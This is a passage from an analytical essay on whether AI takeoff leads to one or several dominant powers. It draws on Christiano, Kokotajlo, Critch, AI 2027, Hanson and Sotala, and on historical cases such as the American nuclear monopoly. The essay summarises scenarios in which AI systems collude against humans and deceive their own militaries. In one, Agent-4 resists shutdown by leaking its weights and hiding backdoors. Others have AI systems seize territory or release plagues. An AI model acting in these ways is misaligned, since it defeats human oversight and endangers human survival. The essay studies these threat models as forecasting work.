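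Growth of this kind is hyperbolic, so the leader pulls further and further ahead of a rival that stays six months behind and uses only its own AI. This would be a slow takeoff if the world economy had earlier doubled over four years, but the gap would still widen.

Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a similar case, in which progress is gradual until AI is somewhat short of human-level general intelligence, then abrupt. Its guess at Christiano's answer is that the runners-up would have almost equally capable AI, could fight back fairly effectively, and would soon reach the level at which the leader had begun to pull away. The leader would be more capable by then, so this answer works only if the lower level is good enough for defence. Issawiki raises the possibility that general AI would still be much better than the narrower systems before it.

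The slow start still matters, because a self-improving system could become the single winner much more easily in a world without other capable AI. Eric Drexler, quoted on the same page, thought any fast takeoff was likely to happen in a world "already far up the slope of a slow takeoff trajectory", where people had already had access to AI that could decide conflicts.

Christiano's example was also about the whole field, and rivals who benefit from each speed-up close their six-month lag faster. Physical inputs may also slow the final phase. A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI progress needs new computers and large experimental training runs, so doubling the number of researchers would not double their output.

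Christiano never treated a slow takeoff as certain. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance. The same comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* puts the chance at 40–50%, but nearly all of that is for takeoffs close to the line between fast and slow. A takeoff that barely counts as fast could have almost as many strong competitors as one that barely counts as slow.

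### From many systems to few

Having many competitors at the start does not ensure that many remain. A longer takeoff reduces the advantage of a fixed head start, but it does not offset a persistent difference in growth rates. Suppose a rival starts level with the leader but always takes one-sixth longer to double its capability. After the leader has doubled ten times, it is 2.7 times as capable as the rival, and after thirty doublings it is nearly 20 times as capable. These ratios are the same whether a doubling takes a week or a year, so a slower takeoff with the same total growth ends with the same gap.

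Christiano's trade argument is the best reply, because it gives a reason for such differences not to last. A project that grows faster than everybody else attracts imitators, and needs to sell to them in order to keep growing. He thought that a project with more computing power than all the others combined would already need to account for a large share of world spending, which would make it more like a coalition of states than a company. (He did accept that a major world power might pull ahead.)

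A slow takeoff also gives governments time to break up or tax a company that is getting too strong. They could equally use that time to nationalise several companies and merge them, leaving fewer centres of control. We can't tell from the speed of the takeoff which a government would choose.

Christiano's scenarios leave open how many AI systems end up dominant. In the first part of *What failure looks like*, many forces survive into the distant future, but the second part ends with a group of AI systems that have escaped human control. Those systems might stay in balance for ever, or one might soon defeat the rest.

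### Many systems acting together

AI systems with different makers might not keep one another in check. In the second part of *What failure looks like*, the systems fail people together without needing to conspire. Each has behaved well because it would have lost influence by misbehaving, and a large enough crisis removes that incentive for all of them at once. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the auditors, regulators and police are also AI systems whose goal is to make the reports look good, so having more of them adds little protection.

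AI systems could also explicitly agree to take control from humans and divide the proceeds. If they then formed a lasting coalition with a single decision-making process, the outcome would be close to Bostrom's singleton, even though no project had gained a long lead. The number of winners would then depend on whether the systems could make and keep such an agreement, and takeoff speed alone does not determine that.

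The best reply is that this danger comes from the systems' goals. Christiano made this objection to the "Production Web." A firm whose AI really served its shareholders could also be fully automated, trade with the rest of the web and produce at nearly maximum efficiency. He asked at what point such a firm would use its resources against its owners. If competition doesn't force it to, some of the powerful systems in a multipolar world could serve humans and use their share of the resources to protect them.

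That reply is more convincing if the systems differ enough not to share the same flaws. But rivals that stay close to the leader by imitating its methods or stealing its models may also copy its mistakes. The spillover that keeps many projects in the race would then make their AI systems more likely to fail in the same way.

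## Fast takeoff with several winners: Critch's Flash Economy

Andrew Critch's "Flash Economy", one of the stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, compresses the events of his "Production Web" into little more than a year. On the first day, a fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency and gives away software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), here meaning businesses run by AI instead of managers. The DAOs look for profitable deals between companies, arrange them by email and take a cut. Five are running by day 30 and dozens by day 60.

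The DAOs find that better bargaining methods earn them more, so they trade for computing power and start their own AI research. By day 90, many of them can predict human institutions, including the stock market, very reliably. One DAO sets up anonymous news sites and leaks true information about companies, choosing leaks that make those companies more willing to deal with DAOs. Other DAOs notice and do the same between days 120 and 180. By then, DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company.

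Most people are delighted. A DAO that grew rich on the stock market buys real-estate companies and builds free houses, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. Governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic, because the DAOs seem to be doing good. Early in the second year, a DAO persuades every nuclear-armed country to give up its weapons, and armed drones visit some of the leaders to pressure them into agreeing.

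Three DAOs then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. One expands faster than the other two, but to avoid a conflict they divide the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors. Each fortifies its own sector in case of a later war. Over the following months, people realise that the DAOs' goals are incompatible with human survival, but it is too late to stop the DAOs. The factories eventually use up the farmland, water or oxygen that humans need.

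Several systems remain powerful for most of the story because capabilities spread faster than any one system can use its lead to gain control. All the DAOs start with the same free software. They can copy a successful trick in weeks, but they need over a year to gain control of land, factories and weapons. If CoinMart had kept the software to itself, its own DAO could have had that time without competitors.

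That explanation stops working once the factories appear, because copying a rival's method within a few weeks would be much too slow. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and gives rise to five more every day. If the number of factories grows fivefold daily, a one-day head start gives a DAO five times as many factories as its rival, and a one-week head start gives it about 78,000 times as many. If each factory occupied a square kilometre, a single factory could multiply to cover all the Earth's land in 12 days. Three DAOs survive this stage because they start at almost the same time and the leader agrees to stop at a border.

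Critch took no position on how fast the events in his story could happen in reality, and accepted that a single system could also cover the Earth with factories. He thought competition made this more likely, since it favours whoever produces fastest. That may be why competitors would build the factories, but it doesn't explain why several competitors would still exist after a fast takeoff.

A fast takeoff could produce several winners in at least four ways. Rivals may copy or steal the leader's capabilities, several projects may start almost together, rivals may sabotage the leader, or the AI systems may strike a bargain.

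### Copying and theft

If a developer doesn't give its AI away, rivals can try to steal it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a disagreement about how much this would help rivals. An intelligence explosion could give one state a decisive advantage, but some analysts think espionage would make that advantage short-lived.

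In *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast, China steals an AI system called Agent-2 from OpenBrain, the leading American company, but the theft doesn't let it catch up. The thieves use an insider's login to copy the system in pieces from 25 servers in under two hours. DeepCent, the Chinese project, has only 10% of the world's AI computing power, compared with OpenBrain's 20%, and advances at about half OpenBrain's pace.

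OpenBrain also keeps improving its AI after the theft. By August 2027, AI makes OpenBrain's research 25 times as fast as it would be without AI, and DeepCent's 10 times as fast. If both projects would move at the same pace without AI, the gap would grow by 15 months of research at that pace every calendar month. By then China has lost its last spy and has to train its next models itself. In the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing, DeepCent's lag grows from two months to three by November.

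So theft preserves several powers only if the thieves can keep getting past security and have enough chips to use what they steal.

Even a model that spreads widely might not create many independent powers. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain's Agent-4 has its own goals and expects its makers to shut it down. It lets Chinese hackers steal it, and later leaks its weights across the internet. More than a dozen countries start using it, hoping to depend less on the United States. But every copy works for Agent-4, which hides backdoors in its hosts' military software. The leak therefore adds only one centre of control, though it could have added a dozen if the AI had obeyed whoever ran it.

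### Near-simultaneous starts

In the same scenario, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are only one month behind it at the start of 2027. The closer race pushes the companies to sell powerful models earlier, because they need revenue and investment. The race also produces a greater variety of AI systems. Unlike Agent-4, Elaris's system, Elara-3, serves its makers faithfully.

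A one-month lag may still be large in a fast takeoff. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week, so a rival one month behind would be about four years of progress behind. To stay close at that pace, the rival would have to cut its lag to days.

Projects that start together can also merge. In the AI Futures Project scenario, NeuroMorph joins Elaris in October 2027, partly because both companies fear OpenBrain's lead. In November the president moves most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris because China has pulled ahead. The United States goes from three leading projects to one in about a month. A close race between countries gives each government a reason to reduce the number of competitors at home.

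### Hanson's emulation economy

Small differences in starting time matter much less if growth speeds up for everybody. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes such a world, in which people scan human brains and run working copies of them on fast computers. An employer can train one of these emulations, or "ems", for a job and then copy it a million times. Hanson says the world economy may double every few weeks. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, gives his baseline as a doubling at least every month, compared with about every 15 years today. At one doubling a month, the economy would grow about 17 million-fold in two years.

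The arrival of ems would probably be sudden as well. In *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, a 2015 grant proposal, Hanson writes that the transition seems "especially jerky and disruptive" because a partial emulation has far less economic value than a complete one. Yet he imagines vast clans competing with each other, rather than one em ruling the world. Each clan would consist of perhaps billions or trillions of copies of one person, and a few hundred people, or at most about a thousand, would supply all the originals.

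Hanson partly assumes a multipolar outcome, since his proposal describes the book as an analysis of one. But he also thinks such outcomes are more likely, and *Superintelligence 17* calls him perhaps the loudest proponent of that view. His main reason, which he also gave in his debate with Yudkowsky, is that progress usually consists of many improvements by many people, which spread through the economy. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he points out that machines took over physical work steadily, rather than one general machine taking over every task at once.

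Growth has also accelerated across a whole economy in the past. Hanson writes in *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, that world output once doubled about every 900 years, and that the Industrial Revolution eventually cut this to about 15 years. If ems sped up every firm equally, each firm's share of the economy would stay the same, however short the doubling time became.

The argument would fail if one project kept emulation to itself for long enough. Hanson's point about partial emulations makes this more plausible, because if they earn little, there may be no industry selling something almost as good.

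But a small project would need a long head start to outgrow the world. Suppose its output is worth $1 billion a year, the rest of the world produces $100 trillion, and only the project's output doubles every month. It would take almost 17 months to catch up with everyone else, which gives rivals over a year to scan some brains of their own. (It could win sooner if it used its ems to attack rather than to produce.)

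The number of ems is also a poor guide to the number of winners. Employers might want copies of the same few people for most jobs. If all the copies of each person acted together as a clan, each clan would be one centre of control, and a society of trillions of ems could have only a handful of dominant clans.

### Sabotage and deterrence

Rivals that can't catch up with the leader might still be able to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state that tries to monopolise superintelligence threatens every other state, because it could dominate them if it succeeds and endanger everyone if it loses control of the AI. Other states therefore have good reason to disable the project before it finishes. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

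A single worried rival could carry out the sabotage. It could start quietly, with spies learning about the project and hackers or insiders corrupting its training. If that failed, the rival could openly attack a data centre's cooling systems or power plants, and then the building itself. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leader could not protect itself well enough. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and push the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

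They want states to make this standoff safer by agreeing in advance on how to respond to one another's projects. States could also put data centres far from cities and allow inspections. An AI inspector might one day examine a site and report only whether it complied with the rules, without revealing secrets.

MAIM would preserve several powers largely by preventing a fast takeoff. Hendrycks and colleagues say the stalemate may postpone superintelligence, though they don't intend it to last indefinitely. MAIM would lead to a fast takeoff with several winners only if sabotage held the leader back until its rivals were ready and they then all went ahead together.

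The deterrent could also fail in a fast takeoff because, as Bostrom noted, outsiders may have no time to react once it begins. Other states have time to notice a large data centre while it is being built, but they might miss a small or well-hidden project.

Sabotage can even help the leader. In the *AI 2027* ending where OpenBrain slows down to make its AI safer, the United States and China attack each other's projects. American attacks and the precautions against them slow China's DeepCent by about 25%, and later by 40%. OpenBrain suffers less, partly because it has more computing power. Sabotage keeps the race close only if the follower can do more damage than it receives.

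The greatest danger is a war that leaves no winners. In Critch's "Flash War", two countries build systems to monitor each other's weapons and retaliate automatically against an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Rendall and colleagues add that states may misjudge the balance of power, because AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

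### Bargains between AI systems

AI systems might avoid such a war by making a deal. The American and Chinese systems make one in both endings of *AI 2027*, but they divide the future differently in each.

In the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing, it builds Agent-5, which secretly works for Agent-4. DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, is much weaker but recognises what Agent-5 is doing. The two AIs agree to support each other against humans. Each tells its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, so both countries give their AIs more control.

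In 2029 the two AIs propose peace, and both countries agree to replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to care about everyone, but it inherits the goals of the two AIs and "has no rival". In 2030 it kills almost all humans.

In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and eventually builds Safer-4, which serves its American overseers. DeepCent-2 still has no loyalty to China, and secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. Safer-4 is in the stronger position, so it gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth, so it will let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for an extra few percent of space.

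The AIs again design a Consensus-1, this time to enforce their treaty, and they design chips that can run only Consensus-1. Around 2030 the Chinese government falls, and countries join a world government under obvious American control.

A bargain can depart further from the balance of power. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the United States and Elara-3 would probably win a war against Agent-4 and China's Deep-2, but they settle for a quarter of space, while Deep-2 gets half and Agent-4 gets the other quarter. Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause. Its opponents care less about destruction, so their threats are more credible.

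A fast takeoff makes any such bargain hard to keep. Suppose the leader has a 75% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything worth having. Fighting is worth 60% of the original total to the leader and 20% to the follower, so both would do better by splitting the total 70 to 30. But if the leader expects a 99% chance of winning next month, fighting then would be worth about 79% to it, more than its 70% share. The leader would do better to sign the deal today and break it next month, so the follower has no reason to trust the leader. The faster the balance of power changes, the sooner the two sides need some way to enforce their promises.

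In the AI Futures Project scenario, making enough treaty-only chips takes nearly a year. For the first few months, countries shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and try to keep hidden computers below 5% of the total. Tamper-resistant devices then let inspectors confirm that nobody is training new AI, and the data centres gradually reopen. The agreement survives because a ban on AI research stops the takeoff until Consensus-1 is running on most of the world's AI chips. It would fail if one side secretly kept enough chips to pull ahead, or if the AIs made a mistake in designing Consensus-1. The AIs themselves aren't entirely sure that Consensus-1 will carry out their deal.

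The leading AI may also see no need for a bargain. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen finds cooperation between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 implausible because their power is so unequal and negotiation would be difficult. This is a serious objection to the racing ending, where Agent-5 is well ahead. But DeepCent-2 understands Agent-5's plan and can bring China into the false peace. The leading AI has a reason to bargain for such help as long as humans could still stop it.

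### Does a binding agreement create a single power?

Hanson defines a unipolar scenario as one in which a single actor "or tight coalition" dominates, so close cooperation alone could make a scenario unipolar. A stricter test is whether any member could still leave the agreement and defend itself.

Critch's three DAOs pass this test. Each keeps its own factories and fortifications and prepares for a possible war. Their agreement divides territory without putting anyone in charge of all three, so there are still three powers. This balance might not last, since one DAO was already expanding faster than the others.

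Consensus-1, by contrast, is very close to Bostrom's singleton. In the ending with Safer-4, its duty to enforce the treaty overrides any later orders, and it will eventually run on most of the world's advanced chips. Anyone who wanted to break the treaty would have to defeat it first.

The AI Futures Project scenario compares it to a government that people accept because it stops their neighbours from stealing. Under such a government, the AIs can still pursue different goals in their own parts of space. Several parties benefit, but only one power can decide whether they fight. In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, a single successor replaces the separate AIs.

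An agreement strong enough to survive a fast takeoff may therefore have to create a single dominant power. The scenarios are only weak evidence for this, because the later one borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. The later scenario's author also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and ran into problems, but did not know whether the problems reflected something about the world or a lack of imagination.

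## Slow takeoff with one winner: Kokotajlo's argument and its correction

In 2019 Christiano described the future he expected as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepted that description for the sake of argument and tried to show that one project could still end up dominant. In an essay that AI Impacts republished that September, he put the chance at 30% or more that a single project, or a single AI, would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to. He called the kind of takeoff Christiano described "soft". It is slow only in that capability never jumps far above trend, and it might last only a few years.

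### Why a lead of months might be enough

Kokotajlo's argument starts with imaginary wars between countries from different decades. He rated military strength on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country had at least that large an advantage over the whole world of thirty years earlier.

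Most of Kokotajlo's evidence was about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. In a dogfight, a pilot could keep shooting down planes thirty years older than their own until the ammunition ran out.

If a 30-year lead was enough to dominate the world at the old pace, then a lead of 3 years should be enough at 10 times that pace, and about 4 months at 100 times. Technology projects often have leads of this size.

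Kokotajlo used a simple model to argue that, contrary to a common objection, a project can pull ahead of the world without innovating faster than everyone else combined. In the model, every project can use all the public ideas plus any it has discovered and kept private. The project with the most private ideas therefore has more ideas to work with than any other, and its lead over the runner-up can grow even though the rest of the world discovers far more in total.

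To stay ahead, the leader also has to keep its secrets and stay funded. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly during the takeoff, because people would still work in much the same companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it. One reader added that a thief might need more than a few months to learn to use a rival's source code as well as the rival does. Another reader expected people to learn faster too.

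In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff, which means they keep using public research but stop publishing their own. The leader starts a year ahead, but leaks, sales and spying cut the lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. But a speed-up of 10 to 100 times makes six months equivalent to only 5 to 50 years, so by his own standard the lead would be large enough only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

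### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake and withdrew the core of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; "DSA" is decisive strategic advantage). He had confused how many ideas ahead the leader was with how long a rival would need to catch up. Many readers had doubted that a leader could stay years ahead throughout a takeoff, but he thought none of them had noticed this mistake.

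He explained the difference with two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car still reaches the motorway three seconds after the first. Likewise, if two projects keep all their discoveries secret and follow the same path, the leader gets further ahead in ideas while its lead in time stays the same.

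Real projects also use other people's discoveries. Suppose 90% of the leader's new ideas are public. Kokotajlo compared this to a strong wind that provides most of the acceleration and pushes both cars equally. The distance between them grows a little, but the time between them shrinks a lot.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the leader is 300 ideas ahead when research everywhere becomes ten times as fast.

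| | Before the speed-up | One year after it |
|---|---|---|
| New public ideas per year | 90 | 900 |
| Leader's new private ideas per year | 10 | 100 |
| Follower's new private ideas per year | 8 | 80 |
| Leader's lead in ideas | 300 | 320 |
| Time the follower needs to close it | about 3 years | about 4 months |

The leader has gained 20 ideas on the follower, but its lead in time has shrunk from three years to four months. The speed-up has also cut the time it needs to dominate from thirty years to three. Its lead is still roughly a tenth of the time it needs, so the faster pace has hardly helped.

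Even if the follower stopped making private discoveries, the leader would need 24 years at the new pace to rebuild a three-year lead. At a hundred times the original pace, it would need a lead of only 0.3 years, which it could build in 2.4 years. In both cases, it would have to make 2,400 private discoveries, over a period containing 240 years' worth of progress at the original pace. In this model, whether the leader can rebuild its lead depends on how much progress the takeoff contains and how much of that progress stays private, while speed affects only how long rebuilding takes.

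One reader of the review suggested using ideas from the start as the unit for measuring the advantage needed for domination. Kokotajlo thought this might be better. He said it would be good evidence for such a model if the number of years' lead needed for domination had fallen in step with the rise in new ideas per year, but he had no data on this.

Takeoff speed could still matter because of leaks. If spies and departing employees carry secrets out at a human pace, a 2.4-year takeoff gives them a tenth of the time that a 24-year takeoff would. Kokotajlo agreed with a reader who made a similar point, and thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier accelerations. But he was unsure whether slower leaks would offset the automatic shrinking of the lead.

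Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin, who compared seven published scenarios of AI takeover, reached a similar view. They expected AI research to speed up more than technology sharing, which depends on people and institutions that AI can't accelerate as easily. A faster takeoff would therefore make several winners less likely, though they were highly uncertain by how much.

### What survives the correction

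A reader of the review argued that the essay's main claim was still true, since a slow takeoff could produce a single winner. Kokotajlo agreed that it could, but thought the corrected argument pointed towards nearly the opposite conclusion. The more widely research is distributed, the harder it is for anyone to keep a lead as progress accelerates.

The leader has a better chance if it does more of the research itself. Kokotajlo thought one corporation would probably get a decisive advantage if it carried out 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. In the example above, with progress at ten times the old pace, raising the leader's private share from 10% to 30% cuts the time it needs from 24 years to 6. Those 6 years still contain 60 years of progress at the old pace, so 30% would be enough only if the takeoff included at least that much progress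 or the leader's share kept rising.

The leader's advantage might well grow. Kokotajlo listed several ways a leader can extend its lead: it can lobby for regulations that keep competitors out, its reputation attracts staff and investors, and more users may give it more data to learn from.

Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed less about countries than about companies. Christiano's main objection to hoarding was that a project has to sell its inventions to pay for computers. Kokotajlo replied that a state could tax the whole AI economy and spend the money on a project that sold nothing. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead and thought it could eventually "win a war handily". He expected this to take less and less time as progress accelerated.

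Kokotajlo also thought a company could win without fighting a government. He imagined it taking over the American state from within, through lobbying and activism enhanced by its technology, and perhaps some "skullduggery". He usually imagined that AI systems the company had built or bought had already taken it over. Taking over a state from within is a much easier way for a small organisation to become powerful than out-researching the world. However, the company would then control only one great power and would still have to deal with the others.

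By the time of the review, the disaster Kokotajlo found most plausible was a version of the second part of *What failure looks like*, in which powerful AI systems from different makers join forces and stage a coup. Such a coalition would count as one winner only if it lasted.

### An advantage in one crucial skill

Kokotajlo's 30-year threshold is for a lead across most of technology. Kaj Sotala had argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) that a much narrower lead might be enough. An AI would gain a decisive advantage from a sudden rise to superhuman intelligence, but it might also gain one from any single means of attack that was stronger than humanity's defenses.

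In Sotala's example, an AI gets very good at biological warfare and moderately good at logistics and production. It releases plagues that devastate human society. It then uses drone factories it bought legally to build its own infrastructure, and takes over abandoned buildings.

A small edge might be enough because attackers often have the easier job. They have to succeed only once, while defenders have to stop every attack. New variants of a disease might also be easier to make than vaccines against them. But Sotala also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thought society had mostly won such contests so far because attackers could not do enough damage.

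How skilled the AI has to be depends partly on its goals. An AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi can use methods that kill everyone, but one whose goal is to make people now alive happy needs a less destructive method, which may be harder to find. An AI that gets its electricity from human-run power stations also needs a way to replace them before it attacks, unless it expects humans to destroy it anyway.

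Sotala makes a good case that an AI could defeat humans without a sudden leap in general intelligence, but a weaker case that there would be only one winner. A plague doesn't infect computers, so if several AI systems already ran their own factories and power stations, an AI that used a plague to get rid of the humans would still have to face the other AIs.

Sotala (2018) describes another scenario in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, in which Google starts to follow the advice of a strategy AI. The company grows more powerful and takes increasingly questionable actions, while code written by the AI secretly sabotages other people's AI projects. Google ends up dominating the world. It widens its lead by slowing its rivals, which a leader could do in a takeoff of any speed.

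A sudden gain in power can also follow slow ones. Sotala (2016) points out in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that an AI that had gradually acquired a great deal of power could later find a way to become far more powerful. By then it would already have money, property and influence, so it would need a smaller jump than an AI starting from nothing.

Sotala also introduced the term *major strategic advantage*, meaning an advantage large enough to threaten a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. Several AI systems could have one at the same time, so it doesn't make its holder the winner. This lower threshold matters because an AI might attack before it can dominate the world. Suppose two AIs could each win if they prepared for long enough, but each worries that the other will strike first. Either might attack early despite poor odds, because its odds would be worse if it waited.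 Several takeovers could fail this way, killing millions of people and leaving no single dominant power.

### How large an advantage is enough?

Clarke and Martin described two intuitions that give very different answers about how large an advantage a project needs. The first, an economic one, is that a project needs a substantial fraction of the world's total of whatever matters most, such as economic output or computing power for AI, to outcompete the rest of the world. In a slow takeoff, it could get that much only through an extraordinary effort to concentrate resources.

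The second is historical. People have repeatedly gained enormous power from a very small start. Hitler controlled a tiny share of the world's resources in 1920, but within about twenty years he had enough power to cause more than ten million deaths. Clarke and Martin concluded that the necessary advantage could range from slightly more ability than one's rivals to a large share of the world's resources.

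Hitler is a better example of a major strategic advantage than of a decisive one, since the rest of the world defeated him. Kokotajlo preferred the example of Hernán Cortés, the Spanish conquistador who landed in Mexico with less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and population and ruled the region three years later. Francisco Pizarro soon did much the same in Peru, which suggests that Cortés was not just lucky.

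Kokotajlo gave these examples in reply to a reader who doubted that the 30-year threshold applied to AI projects. He had derived the threshold from the largest countries, which were already a sizeable part of the world. A country with an eighth of world output has to double only three times to match the whole, while a billion-dollar project has to double about 17 times.

Cortés's conquest of Mexico shows that income can be a very poor guide to who will conquer whom. But he also had thousands of local allies, and a smallpox epidemic killed many of his opponents. An AI project could not count on similar advantages.

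One reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested using the economic view as an upper limit. An AI that controlled more than half of world output could probably win by military force alone, and any special talent for persuasion or sabotage would reduce the share it needed. This sensibly combines the two intuitions, although nobody knows how far below half the required share might be.

Nuclear weapons may make even that upper limit too low. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising a podcast discussion of AI and nuclear deterrence, reports the view that a 95% effective first strike would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged, because an enemy with 1,000 warheads would still have 50. The attacker would need to be almost certain of destroying everything, and it can't rehearse a first strike on the real target. Hacking the networks that connect leaders to their weapons might work better than bombing command bunkers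 700 metres underground.

The EA Forum entry on decisive strategic advantage similarly notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, and may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had a decisive strategic advantage during the Cold War by Bostrom's definition, because neither could make the other obey. One of Kokotajlo's readers had suggested that both did, since each could have wiped out humanity.

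### Britain's lead and the army of 1939

No great power has ever been thirty years ahead of all the others, so we can't test Kokotajlo's threshold directly against history. Britain in the early Industrial Revolution is an obvious candidate for a country that might have kept such a lead. According to Kokotajlo, it passed laws to keep its new technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise.

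Kokotajlo thought an AI company could keep secrets better than Britain did. Spies could steal from anywhere in Britain's economy and had decades to do it, while an AI company might have to guard its ideas for only a few years. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes Britain a poor precedent for success, because Britain failed to keep its technology to itself and we have to infer that an AI company would manage it.

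Britain did acquire the most populous empire in history. A reader of the review thought the Western European powers together had come close to a decisive advantage. But their colonies were mostly in places that had not industrialised, where the technological gap was very large. Kokotajlo said that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted.

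The colonial record therefore supports Kokotajlo's claim that a large enough technological lead makes conquest possible. It also shows that several powers can have such a lead over the rest of the world without having one over each other. The number of winners depended on the gap between the leading power and its nearest rival, which stayed small while technology spread among the industrial countries.

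Another objection, from a reader, is that if the Germany of 1939 found itself in 1910, it would soon lose its ability to make war. It lacked the reserves of fuel and munitions to conquer Western Europe, and it relied on imports. Until 1941, the real Germany got supplies from the Soviet Union that Tsarist Russia could not have provided.

Kokotajlo replied that Germany would conquer Western Europe before its economy collapsed, and could then use the industry there. The reader doubted that the factories of 1910 could supply enough fuel and steel of the right quality, and expected the tanks to run out of petrol. Kokotajlo admitted that the reader might be right and called himself "just an armchair general".

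Another reader pointed out that a modern aircraft manufacturer sent back thirty years would lack the materials and components it normally buys from other firms. An AI company might likewise be decades ahead in software but still depend on chips that its competitors can also buy. Its overall lead would then be smaller than its lead in software.

Superior weapons also don't guarantee political control. The reader who raised the problem of German supplies cited the American invasion of Afghanistan, where most of the serious weapons dated from a war that ended in 1989. The United States had an overwhelming military advantage but failed politically. An AI that wanted to govern people would face similar difficulties, though one willing to kill them instead might not.

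### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The American arsenal was very small at first and reached its largest size of the period just as the monopoly ended. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives 6 warheads for 1945, 11 for 1946, 32 for 1947, 110 for 1948 and 235 for 1949. Vaynman and Williams (2005) put the total at 200 by 1949.

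In May 1949, American officers reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff on what such an arsenal could achieve. Their report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days, mainly with atomic bombs, would kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%.

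They did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. They thought the bombing would make most Soviet people more willing to fight, and would not seriously impair the army's ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. They expected Soviet forces to weaken later as fuel and equipment ran short. They also assumed that every planned bomb would reach its target, because a separate study was examining whether the bombers could get through.

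The report is strong evidence that the monopoly was not a decisive advantage, but some of its conclusions were guesswork. The Joint Chiefs' draft reply called the psychological ones informed opinions on a controversial subject. Harmon and colleagues also considered only the first phase of the attack, and they thought using the bomb early would make it much easier for other Allied forces to win. The United States might therefore have won a long war.

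Martin considers that insufficient. By his definition, a country has a decisive advantage when resistance is futile and it can dictate terms. He thinks that in 1949 the United States could probably have crippled a Soviet advance into Western Europe, but could not have got enough bombers through to devastate the Soviet homeland. The Soviet Union had kept fighting in the Second World War despite losing a huge part of its population and industry.

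One participant in an online discussion of the monopoly argued that this underestimates what the United States could have done. It had few bombs partly because it did not plan to use its monopoly for conquest. If it had kept weapons production at wartime levels and gone on fighting for control of the air, a few bombs on capitals and major factories might have made any government surrender. A larger arsenal would certainly have helped, but Harmon and colleagues did not expect a surrender even if attacks on 70 urban areas succeeded, so a dozen bombs would probably not have been enough.

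The United States was also reluctant to try. Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread among post-war military planners, but that leaders were often cryptic in supporting it because it conflicted with an American ideal of never striking first. Giving up the bomb was also unpopular. According to the Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb*, revelations about Soviet espionage made it harder for President Truman to argue for international control. The United States kept its monopoly for as long as it could, but did not use it to dominate the world.

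Later American leads did not last either. The Soviet Union eventually matched American advances including hydrogen bombs, smaller warheads, longer-range missiles and greater accuracy (Norris 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*). The American stockpile reached 31,255 warheads in 1967, but Norris concludes that the United States could never sustain its superiority or take advantage of it.

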